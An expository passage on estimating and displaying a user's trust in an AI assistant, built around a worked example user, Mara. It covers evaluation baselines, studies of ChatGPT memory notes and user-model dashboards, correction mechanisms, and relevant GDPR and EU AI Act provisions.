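Average error in estimated trust levels can undervalue a program that detects changes. For example, 100 users might rate their trust twice, a month apart, with 85 giving the same answer, ten falling by 0.3 and five rising by 0.3. The persistence baseline, which predicts no change, has an average error of 15 × 0.3 ÷ 100, or 0.045. A program that follows every change but is always off by 0.05 has a larger average error, even though it detects the ten losses of trust that the baseline misses.

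The designer therefore needs one score for levels and another for changes. The score for changes should include the share of real falls in trust that the program caught and the share of its alarms that were correct. If the program beats persistence only on changes, the assistant can use it to decide when to ask Mara a question, while her last answer remains the estimate. If it beats persistence on neither score, the designer should leave it out.

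Programs that may make no prediction when unsure also need to be checked on only the conversations where they do make one. On a small set of conversations, Wen and colleagues limited how often a program could be wrong and counted a conversation without a prediction as free of error. The average error was 7.7 per cent across all the conversations, but 57 per cent across those where the program made a prediction.

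### Ten conversations with a voice agent

*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test of whether a program can track a relationship with an AI agent. Twenty-four university students talked to InteLLA, a voice agent that remembers earlier conversations, for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. After each session they rated five things from 1 to 7: familiarity, comfort with disclosing personal matters, how well the agent seemed to remember and understand them, the quality of the conversation, and enjoyment. They did not rate trust. The researchers collected 94.6 per cent of the planned ratings.

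In an exploratory analysis, the best predictor of a rating was often the rating from the previous session. Comfort with disclosure rose by about 0.08 points per session, but the other four ratings showed no reliable growth. The average slope for familiarity was almost zero. These students' ratings therefore give little support to a rapport score that rises with the number of sessions.

Because the last rating predicted so much, Sumida and colleagues also studied sudden changes. They counted a change in rating as a fall or a rise if it was more than one standard deviation below or above the average change. One student described being disappointed when InteLLA forgot the name of the student's cat and repeated questions. The student then began to treat the sessions as speaking practice instead of trying to build a relationship.

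The researchers extracted 351 features from the students' words, voices and video, and trained a statistical model on 23 students at a time to make predictions about the remaining one. *Detection* used behaviour up to and including the session in which the change happened, and *forecasting* used only earlier sessions. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the program catches more of the events. A perfect program scores 1, and random guessing scores about the event's frequency.

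| Rating | Frequency of falls | Falls, detection | Falls, forecasting | Frequency of rises | Rises, detection | Rises, forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 0.173 | 0.154 | 0.237 | 0.168 | 0.219 | 0.159 |
| Comfort with disclosure | 0.089 | 0.073 | 0.196 | 0.158 | 0.197 | 0.165 |
| Perceived memory | 0.119 | 0.126 | 0.119 | 0.144 | 0.200 | 0.169 |
| Conversational quality | 0.168 | 0.204 | 0.145 | 0.228 | 0.300 | 0.249 |
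| Enjoyment | 0.104 | 0.136 | 0.116 | 0.139 | 0.185 | 0.171 |

The model detected rises better than falls for all five ratings. This is partly because rises were mostly more common, which also raises the score for guessing, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Averaged over the five ratings, the model scored 0.220 for rises, compared with 0.167 for guessing, and 0.139 for falls, compared with 0.131 for guessing. At least in this study, the model was barely better than guessing at detecting from a student's behaviour that the relationship had just got worse.

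Falls in familiarity and in comfort with disclosure were easier to forecast than to detect. Sumida and colleagues suggest that these falls build up over several sessions as people depart from their usual behaviour, whereas conversational quality drops within one session. That may be right, but the detection model had data from the current session as well as all the earlier behaviour, so the extra information apparently made it worse. With 351 features and as few as 18 falls to learn from, chance patterns could easily produce this result.

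The trained models beat three simple forecasting rules in 10 of 12 comparisons, which also covered changes in several ratings at once. The researchers used the best of seven feature sets in each case, which biases the comparison in the models' favor. None of the simple rules used the level of the last rating. A test of changes also needs a baseline that does, because a student who has just given a 7 can only stay there or fall.

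Missing a sharp fall in enjoyment matters because the user often doesn't recover from it. Enjoyment returned to its earlier level after only 11 of 21 sharp falls, while 21 of 28 sharp rises lasted.

### A test procedure

The designer sets the question, the schedule and the scoring rules before the test begins, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. The question should be the one whose answer the estimate is meant to predict. The assistant saves its estimate each time before the user is asked the question, and the designer scores that estimate against the user's answer. The assistant may use the answer to update its estimate only after the scoring.

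Some check-ins should come on random working days, perhaps one each fortnight. Others should come when the evidence conflicts, for example when Mara complains about the figures and then approves a run of invoices unchanged. The designer has to score the two kinds separately. If the estimate is badly wrong in 2 of 20 random check-ins and in 6 of 10 that followed a conflict, the pooled error rate is 27 per cent, although the rate in ordinary use is closer to 10 per cent.

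The form shouldn't show Mara her previous rating or the assistant's current estimate. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tried to predict clinicians' daily assessments of patients and found no method that consistently improved on simple rules, including copying the previous day's answers. The clinicians could see those answers while filling in their form, so the assessments may have stayed similar partly for that reason and not only because the patients changed little. The data don't show how much each contributed.

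Messages that explicitly contradict the estimate are best tried on test accounts. Once the estimate has settled near 0.9, the designer sends "I no longer trust your figures; I'd say 0.2" and counts the turns until the estimate for figures is within 0.1 of 0.2. As controls, the designer also checks that the estimate for wording stays where it was and that a remark such as "I don't trust this client" doesn't lower the estimate of the user's trust in the assistant.

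A test should check the system's replies as well as count the turns until the stored number changes, because a model can identify the right response and still not produce it. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on conversations in which an invented user's preference stayed the same, became doubtful or changed. When the preference changed, an acceptable reply could ask about it or adjust to it, but could not simply act on the old one.

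| State of the preference | Acceptable reply chosen from four options | Acceptable reply written freely |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.3% | 83.1% |
| Uncertain | 82.4% | 36.9% |
| Revised | 83.5% | 47.9% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent in the first column of results. In the second column, the most common error was continuing to act on the old preference. Mara's designer should therefore also count the turns until the assistant starts showing her invoices again.

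To test how the history affects the estimate, the designer can replay a user's latest session with the user's full history, with no history, and with another user's history. For the run with no history, the designer has to clear the score, the written note and any earlier conversation still in the model's input. If all three runs give the same estimate, the history has no effect on it. If the estimate is further from the user's next answer with the full history than with none, the history is making the estimate less accurate.

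The next test uses sessions in which the user was polite but dissatisfied, like Alex's conversation with the therapy chatbot. The designer picks ones where the user wrote "thanks, that's helpful" but afterwards gave a low rating, then replays them with and without the polite phrases. The estimate should be low both times. If it drops sharply when the polite phrases are removed, the program has been treating politeness as trust.

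Such sessions should come from real users where possible. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a language model extract facts about users from real and artificial conversations. Human judges found an additional 22 per cent of the extracted facts problematic when the conversations were real. The most common fault was overgeneralisation, such as concluding from one translation request that somebody "is learning French". The judges were hired annotators who agreed with one another only moderately, but users can also judge such inferences themselves. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) had 18 people evaluate 215 inferences drawn from their own ChatGPT histories. On average, the participants reacted with more curiosity than distress.

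Finally, the designer should report every score by language and user group. If the estimate is badly wrong for 5 per cent of 900 English speakers and 30 per cent of 100 Hindi speakers, the overall figure is 7.5 per cent, which hides the problem. Dey and colleagues found an error rate 4.1 percentage points higher in Hindi and Indonesian than in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The designer should also report separate scores for new users, long-standing users and people who write tersely, since terse messages give the program less evidence.

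### What the questions disturb, and who doesn't answer

Asking users about their trust may change it. Mara might not have thought about the assistant's figures for weeks until she gets a form about whether she trusts them. She may then check one, find an error and give a lower rating than she would have given the day before. *EduGage* acknowledges that its minute-by-minute questions may have affected the attention they were meant to measure, but the study couldn't estimate the effect because everyone had the same schedule. In Srinivasan and Thomason's short sessions, rating trust hardly changed how people used the advice.

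A designer with enough users can measure whether asking about trust changes it. Half of them, chosen at random, answer a question about their trust every week for two months. The other half answer it only on the last day, when the first half answer it too. If the two groups' average trust on that day differs by more than chance would explain, the weekly questions have changed it.

Refusals are harder to deal with. Suppose 100 users receive the question, 40 answer, and 30 of those, or 75 per cent, say they trust the assistant. The true figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if none of the other 60 trust it, to 90 per cent, if all of them do. Collecting more answers only from people who are willing to respond wouldn't narrow that range.

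Some evidence suggests that the missing people are less trusting. One participant in the screen-watching study told Shaikh and colleagues, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing." All five participants knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance, so the study was unlikely to include anyone who distrusted the people behind the program. In the e-mail study, participants skipped statements that violated their privacy. One skipped statement came from a phishing e-mail and was completely wrong, despite its fairly high confidence. Only 7 of 180 statements were missing, so even if all seven were false, the share accepted would fall from 76 to about 73 per cent. With a refusal rate of 60 per cent, the error could be much larger.

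Neither study compared the trust of people who took part with that of people who refused. A designer can learn a little about the difference by offering a random sample of non-responders a one-click version of the question, once, with an easy way to decline. If Mara declines, the estimate of her trust shouldn't change, as with any other silence, but her last answer keeps getting older.

### When to stop using the estimate

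The designer should decide in advance when the assistant will suspend the estimate. Simple rules work best for a single user, who gives too few answers for statistics. The assistant could suspend the estimate when the time since the user's last report is longer than any gap in the test, since errors tend to grow as reports get older. It could also do so when two consecutive answers fall well outside the range it predicted, or when the user repeatedly contradicts the estimate in ordinary use, as when Mara has twice told the assistant that it is wrong about what she trusts it to do.

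The designer should also suspend the estimate, until it has been tested again, when the system gets a new language model, a new kind of task or a language that the test didn't cover. The designer should do the same if, over a series of random check-ins across all users, assuming that each user will repeat their last answer predicts the answers better than the program does.

Monitoring across many users needs more care because frequent checks produce false alarms. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that testing calibration every day at the usual 5 per cent threshold will almost certainly produce a false alarm within a year. Even with weekly tests, the chance of one within a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 per cent, if the results are independent. The paper describes a monitor that limits the probability of any false alarm, however long it runs. *Monitoring the calibration of probability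 forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) uses a control chart that adds up evidence of miscalibration over time and signals when the total gets too large.

If suspension only means that Mara sees more drafts and answers one question, a false alarm is a minor inconvenience, so the designer can make the rule fairly sensitive. During a suspension, the assistant acts without review only where she has explicitly allowed it, and shows her everything else before sending it. When she finishes her next batch of drafts, it asks her the check-in question.

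## Recording the estimate, showing it to the user and accepting corrections

Mara can't correct an estimate she doesn't know about. ChatGPT users may well be in this position with the notes it saves about them. Dash, Wu and colleagues examined 2,050 of these notes in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (ACM Web Conference, 2026). The notes came from 80 people who had requested their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donated them to the researchers.

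### What ChatGPT wrote down

The researchers found no request to remember anything for 96 per cent of the notes. They searched the message before each note for words such as "remember", "store" and "save", so they would have missed requests in unusual wording, though probably too few to change the result much. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) searched in four languages and allowed for typing errors. They also found no request for more than 95 per cent of the notes, among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

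Dash and colleagues found that 52 per cent of the notes they examined contained psychological information, usually a wish or goal but sometimes a feeling or belief. One note that comes close to a trust estimate describes a user who relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. The note is about reliance, and neither reason has much to do with trust. If a later summary kept only "relies heavily on ChatGPT", the user's lack of alternatives would look like trust.

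Dash and colleagues conclude that most notes represent the conversations faithfully, and report that 84 per cent are grounded in the user's text. They measure grounding by how many of a note's words also appear in the user's history, including earlier notes. The figure falls to 47 per cent when they compare each note with only the message that prompted it. Some of that difference arises because the full history contains more words to match.

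A note can also reuse someone's words but change their meaning. One person wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the person might have been making a playlist for a friend. The researchers used a language model to judge the notes, and it rated this one as weakly supported. It rated 9 per cent of all notes as weakly supported or unsupported, and another 14 per cent as logical inferences. The 65 people with any notes had about 32 each, so an average user among them would have about three poorly supported notes and four inferences, written in the same form as the facts.

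Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT often recorded passing symptoms in its notes as lasting medical traits. A trust estimate could go wrong in the same way if Mara complained about one invoice and the assistant recorded that she distrusts its figures.

### What OpenAI has changed since

Both audits describe an older version of ChatGPT's memory. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a new version, in which a background process draws on many conversations and keeps rewriting ChatGPT's memory. Users can read a summary of this memory, correct it and give instructions about which topics ChatGPT should bring up. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes a related feature called sources, which shows what information ChatGPT used to personalise a particular answer.

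The new version also updates notes as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI's score for accuracy over time rose from 52.2 per cent in 2025 to 75.1 per cent in 2026. This is a large improvement, but although the program can use the date to work out that a trip is over, it can't use it to work out that Mara's trust has changed.

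Users can see more than before, but not everything. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the summary may omit details and that the list of sources may not include every factor behind an answer. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved note based on it. To remove a detail completely, a user may have to look through the summary, saved notes, old chats, files and connected apps.

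Another option, "Don't mention this again", reduces later references to a piece of information without deleting its source. For a trust estimate, an option like this could leave the user worse off. If Mara's assistant stopped writing "since you trust me" but still used the estimate to decide which drafts to show her, she would lose the only visible sign of the estimate. She needs separate controls to stop the assistant from mentioning an inference, to stop it from using the inference, and to delete the inference.

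Some users preferred the older list of separate notes. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a user called Deltarune complains that an automatic summary can't preserve exceptions and priorities as reliably as the list. Another user there compared saved memories to a database and the summary to a dashboard. An OpenAI employee replied that the company doesn't intend to replace saved memories with the summary, and the help page says that users can switch back to the list where that option is available.

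A few complaints from heavy users don't show how common the problem is. But their point applies to trust estimates, because Mara can delete a wrong line from a list much more easily than she can remove a wrong assumption that runs through a paragraph.

### Observations below, inferences above

Shaikh and colleagues' General User Model has a better structure because it keeps evidence and conclusions in separate layers. The lower layer contains observations, such as an e-mail or a screenshot, each with its source, time and an identifying number. The upper layer contains *propositions*, statements the program has inferred about the user. Each proposition has a confidence score, a short explanation and links to the observations that support it. The same observation can support several propositions.

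In one of their examples, the user receives a wedding invitation. The program assigns a confidence of 1.0 to the proposition that the user is invited to the wedding, because the invitation is on the screen. It assigns only 0.4 to its inference that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, because nobody has mentioned one. When new evidence arrives, the program retrieves related propositions and rewrites them and their confidence scores. A proposition whose confidence falls to zero no longer appears in ordinary searches but stays in the record, so the user can still find out what the program once concluded.

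Each proposition also has a decay factor, which is supposed to show how quickly it goes out of date. The paper gives "Author is a Ph.D. student" a factor of 1.0 and describes it as slow to decay, while a passing state such as debugging a program gets 0.6. However, its formula for the weight of a proposition in a search is

weight = e^(−2 × decay factor × age in days)

After one day, the weight is 0.14 with a factor of 1.0 and 0.30 with a factor of 0.6. This formula makes the lasting fact fade faster, so either the examples or the formula must be backwards. Mara's designer can avoid this kind of mistake by giving every inference an expiry date, which is also easy to understand without a formula.

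The table shows a bad entry and a good one for the same set of approvals.

| Field | Bad entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Mara trusts the drafts and prefers not to be bothered with routine ones | Mara may be satisfied with the wording of routine e-mails to existing clients |
| Type | None given | Inference |
| Source | "Past conversations" | Links to 40 drafts approved unchanged, 12 of them in one late evening, and to 2 that she rewrote; no statement from Mara |
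| Date | Updated today | Inferred on 8 May from events between 2 March and 7 May |
| Confidence | High | 0.6, because users confirmed about six in ten such inferences in the last test |
| Expiry | None | 8 June, or earlier if she comments on the wording |
| Permitted uses | Personalisation | Shortening greetings and deciding when to ask her; never sending unread e-mails or leaving out caveats |

The date in the bad entry is especially misleading. The assistant may have rewritten the sentence today, but the newest evidence for it could be from March. "Personalisation" is also too broad, because it could cover anything from a shorter greeting to an e-mail that Mara never sees.

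The good entry makes a narrower claim and includes the evidence against it. If Mara deletes some of the 40 approvals from her history, the program can follow the links and recalculate or withdraw the inference. Her own answers belong in the lower layer, stored with the questions.

### Making a correction last

Suppose Mara reads the good entry and types, "No, I just don't have time to edit them." In Gumbo, the assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built on their user model, people can edit, delete or add propositions directly. But when they give feedback on a suggestion, Gumbo records it as an ordinary observation and the model sets its weight. If Mara's assistant treated her correction this way, her forty approvals might still outweigh it.

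Her statements outrank inferences, and that includes her correction, so only a later statement from her should replace it. She knows whether the wording of her e-mails satisfies her, and her word on that is better evidence than the program's inference. She can still be wrong about other things. If she says that she never approved a certain draft but the log records that she did, the assistant should keep both the log entry and her comment.

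The program has to record that Mara rejected the inference, because if it only deletes the inference, the forty approvals still in the log could lead it to the same conclusion overnight. It then has to compare every new inference with the rejected one by subject, since an exact text match would miss a reworded version such as "Mara has no complaints about the drafts". The rule that her correction takes priority should be in the ordinary code around the language model, where it can't be lost in a summary.

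When a user rejects an inference, the program also has to correct anything it derived from that inference. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested systems that corrected a fact but kept an outdated conclusion based on it. Accuracy on 462 later questions was 90.7 per cent with the old conclusion in memory and 99.6 per cent without it. Replacing the conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same form and length gave 99.1 per cent, so the conclusion's content lowered accuracy, not the extra text. The longer the system waited before checking, the more conclusions it built on the error.

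Chao and colleagues likewise found that models had particular difficulty when one change made several other memories invalid. If Mara's assistant concluded from her supposed satisfaction that she wanted to see fewer drafts, it has to withdraw that conclusion too. An ordinary program can find such conclusions by following the links between entries, without relying on the model.

The program shouldn't overwrite the old entries, however, because corrections can be mistaken. In an example from *MoM* (2026), someone raises a client's budget from $30,000 to $50,000 and changes it back a week later because the increase was an error. A memory that overwrites its entries would no longer have the original $30,000 entry. Mara might similarly rate the assistant's figures at 0.2 and then discover that the mistake was in her own spreadsheet. If she withdraws the rating, the program should restore her previous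 answer from March with its original date, because withdrawing a later rating doesn't make the earlier one more recent.

To test this, the designer can make a correction on a test account, run several updates and check that the rejected inference doesn't return in any wording.

### How people react to seeing inferences about themselves

Monteiro and colleagues adapted the General User Model to read exported ChatGPT histories, and their 18 participants could trace each inference about themselves back to the messages behind it. The participants chose one inference from each of six categories, such as interests and goals. From each category, the program then added the remaining inference it rated most sensitive.

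On scales from 1 to 5, participants' average ratings were 4.33 for interest and 1.67 for feeling upset. Their average comfort with the inferences was about 4, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

Inferences that seemed both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.74. The average was 3.17 for those that seemed intrusive but not surprising, and 4.82 for those rated lowest on both. This suggests that explaining in advance what the system infers might reduce discomfort. But the unsurprising inferences may have concerned things people had discussed openly, in which case an explanation would help less.

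Some discomfort came from *misrepresentation*. The program took a detail from a job advert that one participant had pasted into a chat and treated it as a fact about the participant. It inferred a habit from another participant's single request, and she wanted to answer, "chat, you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time."

Correct inferences could also be unwelcome. Participants considered 166 of the 215 inferences accurate, but didn't think 23 of those were useful for the system to know. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Users could object to an accurate trust estimate for the same reason, so Mara should be able to turn it off without showing that it is wrong.

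Unexpected uses also bothered people. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI platform used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for the user. Participants had chosen to deal with the platform but not with the other companies. Mara might accept the assistant using a trust estimate to shorten its greetings to her, but object if it passed the estimate to a scheduling tool that moves her appointments.

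Participants wanted to correct or withdraw inferences, restrict their use, let them expire, and approve each outside recipient. Several also objected to broad conclusions drawn from a single remark. The good entry for Mara meets most of these wishes, but it needs another field to record permission for each recipient.

These 18 people may have been unusually relaxed about a system making inferences about them, because they knew AI well and had agreed to upload their chat histories to a research tool. The inferences also came from the researchers' program, so they may differ from ChatGPT's own. None of the six categories was trust in the chatbot.

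### User models open to inspection

People who design educational software have been working on such controls since the 1990s. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, argued that user models should be *scrutable*, meaning that users can find out what a model contains and why, and can change it. Her um toolkit stored each piece of evidence with its source. It drew a conclusion only when another program needed one, and that program could choose how to weigh the evidence. Mara's assistant could also store the evidence and recalculate its estimate each time it needs one, so that an old estimate wouldn't override her correction.

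Susan Bull and Helen Pain's program Mr Collins, which they described in 1995, taught students where to put pronouns in European Portuguese. It showed its confidence in the student's grasp of each rule next to the student's own confidence. If the two differed, the student could challenge the program's assessment and take a short test to settle the matter. Mara can also challenge an estimate of her trust, but no test could prove her wrong about her own attitude, so the system has to accept her answer.

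### A dashboard for the model's guesses

Kay and Bull worked with models that designers had built to be readable. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to expose a language model's internal estimates of its user. They had language models write thousands of conversations with invented users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, then trained probes to predict these attributes from the activations of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. On held-out conversations, the best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

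The dashboard displayed the four guesses beside the chat, each with the probe's confidence as a percentage. Users could also fix an attribute at a chosen value, and the program then steered the model's activations toward that value. The effects could be hard to predict. The model had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it stated that there were no direct flights. One participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, changed the same setting and got an eight-day itinerary.

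Nineteen people tried the system while planning a party outfit, a trip and an exercise programme. They used an ordinary chat window, then the dashboard, then the dashboard with its controls. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education matched participants' own reports in 78 per cent of cases.

The 78 per cent figure is poor evidence that the dashboard could tell these participants apart, because they were a very uniform group. All had at least a college degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. A display that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right about 86 per cent of the time, or 82 per cent if both participants over 35 were also over 64. This comparison is slightly unfair, because choosing that constant answer requires knowing who took part. Averaged over all turns, the dashboard's readings were also less accurate for women (58.6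 per cent) than for men (70.4 per cent).

Participants strongly wanted to see the model's guesses, rating this wish 6.11 out of 7. Even someone uncomfortable with the guesses might agree with the participant who said, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it." Some participants used the controls to uncover bias. Three got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Another participant, a woman who also got better answers that way, said she was sad that the better setting didn't match her profile.

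### What a displayed trust reading could establish

In October 2026, *How High Is 0.6?* re-examined the user-attribute probes of Chen and colleagues. The paper compared them with a simple classifier that saw only short sequences of words and characters from the conversations and was right 92 to 98 per cent of the time. Every probe behind the displayed readings scored within the classifier's margin of error, so the published accuracies don't show that the activations contained anything that wasn't already evident from the text.

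These scores don't rule out that the model holds a detailed picture of its user either. The invented users were written to reveal their attributes, so even if the model held such a picture, a probe had almost no room to do better than a classifier using only the words. The simple classifier's accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 per cent when the researchers trained it on conversations generated by one language model and tested it on conversations generated by another. We would need probe scores from the same test to know whether probes cope better with a change of style.

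The dashboard study also found that pushing the activations in a certain direction changed the model's answers. This result doesn't show how much the model was already using that direction. One man's reading was "female" while the model was suggesting dresses to him, so the display was wrong about him but matched the model's behaviour.

Suppose a designer added a fifth bar to the dashboard, labelled "trust". It might go up because Mara wrote "perfect, thank you", which a word counter could also have detected. The designer would have to compare the probe with a word counter on real conversations in which users didn't mention trust, to see whether the probe adds anything. The designer would also have to change the activations and watch the replies, to see whether the model uses what the probe reads. Even a probe that passed both tests might only have found the model's mistaken estimate of Mara's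 trust, so the designer would still need to ask her how much she trusts the system.

Until someone has done this work, "the wording of your recent messages resembles that of trusting users" would be a more accurate label than "the AI thinks you trust it". Many designers would probably leave the bar out if they had to label it that way.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that this can include opinions and assessments. A trust estimate attached to Mara's account is therefore almost certainly personal data, even though it is a guess and may be wrong.

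Article 15 of the GDPR lets people obtain a copy of their data, which is how participants in the ChatGPT audit got theirs. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay, and to complete an incomplete record with their own statement. If someone disputes the accuracy of their data, Article 18 lets them restrict its use while the company checks. For a trust estimate, that would mean suspending use of the score as soon as Mara disputes its accuracy.

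A company might reply that the score is accurate because its formula produced 0.9. But in *Nowak*, the court said that accuracy depends on the purpose for which the data was collected. If the score is meant to represent Mara's trust and she says that her trust is 0.6, then 0.9 is wrong for that purpose. The GDPR doesn't mention trust scores, so a court could disagree. A company could more easily defend an entry labelled as an inference from 8 May, which is a much weaker claim. The law is also easier to apply to a stored score or note than to activations, which may exist only while the model is computing a reply.

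The evidence behind an estimate can be more sensitive than the estimate itself. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion and certain other subjects, but not to data about trust in software. However, the note about the user with limited access to doctors might reveal something about that person's health. Dash and colleagues found specially protected data in 7 per cent of ChatGPT's notes. This figure is approximate because a language model classified the notes, and it agreed with human annotators only 74 per cent of the time on average.

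The EU's AI Act adds rules for *emotion recognition systems*, which it defines as systems that identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data produced by technical processing of their physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, inferring emotions from the way someone types meets this definition, but analysing the content of a text does not. The rules therefore don't cover a program that reads only Mara's words, but they may cover one that analyses her voice or face.

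It may also matter whether trust counts as an emotion. The Act's examples include satisfaction and amusement but not trust, and Lee and See define trust as an attitude. That distinction would be hard to maintain for a program that lowers Mara's trust score when it detects annoyance in her voice.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer who gave staff an assistant that read trust from their faces would take a serious legal risk. From 2 August 2026, under the Act's timetable, anyone who uses an emotion recognition system outside these settings must inform the people exposed to it. The Act also classes these systems as high-risk, which brings further duties.

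In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, so a designer should check which dates now apply. It also proposed treating information as personal data only for an organisation that can reasonably identify the person. Mara's score would still count as personal data, because the company that stores it also runs her account. Her office is in Leeds, where the UK's own version of the GDPR gives her similar rights. The AI Act applies to British products mainly when companies offer them in the EU or people there use their output.

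### The side effects of showing it

Showing users an estimate of their attitude can change that attitude. In the study by Chen and colleagues, ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its picture of them was right. But a chatbot that guesses Mara's age correctly can still add up her invoices wrongly, so the correct guess might lead her to trust it more for a bad reason.

Seeing a score can also influence Mara's next answer. If the screen shows 0.9, she may answer 0.8 when she would otherwise have said 0.6. The assistant should therefore ask for her rating before showing its estimate. To measure this effect, a designer can show the estimate to a random half of users before they answer. If their ratings average 0.80 and the other half's average 0.66, seeing the estimate raised ratings by about 0.14, provided the groups are large enough to rule out chance.

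Numbers can also look more exact than they are. A display that reads "Trust: 87%" might mean that Mara trusts the assistant a great deal, or that a program is 87 per cent sure she belongs in the "trusting" category, which could be true even if her trust is fairly modest. She can't tell which. A sentence is clearer: "In March you rated your trust in me with routine e-mails at 6 out of 10. I don't have a newer answer." If the program keeps a range that has widened to between 0.3 and 0.9, the assistant would do better to ask her than to show her the range.

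Showing users every note can shift the work of checking to them. If Mara had 32 notes, the average in the ChatGPT audit, and spent 20 seconds on each, she would need nearly 11 minutes to check them, and some would soon change. Monteiro and colleagues point out that reviewing each inference respects its context but takes effort, while setting general preferences takes less effort but loses that context. They do not settle how to balance the two.

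Users can't do much to prevent unwanted inferences, either. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 people short texts and asked which personal attributes a language model could infer from them. The participants did only slightly better than chance. When they tried to rewrite the texts to block a particular inference, they succeeded in 28 per cent of cases.

Software can do this better. Dash and colleagues trained language models to rephrase users' questions, for example by turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. More than 94 per cent of the rephrased questions kept the system from attributing the sensitive information to the user. But this won't work for everything Mara writes. If a program turned "I no longer trust your figures" into a general question about accounting, it would remove the sentence most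 useful to the assistant.

Mara's assistant can limit how much she has to review by asking her only about the inferences that would noticeably change what it does, and letting the rest expire.

Correcting an estimate can also be unpleasant. One participant in the dashboard study thought that people with little money might dislike having to set their own status to "low". Mara may feel just as awkward lowering a slider marked "trust" while the assistant is being friendly to her. She should be able to switch on "Show me every draft" without rating anything or giving a reason.
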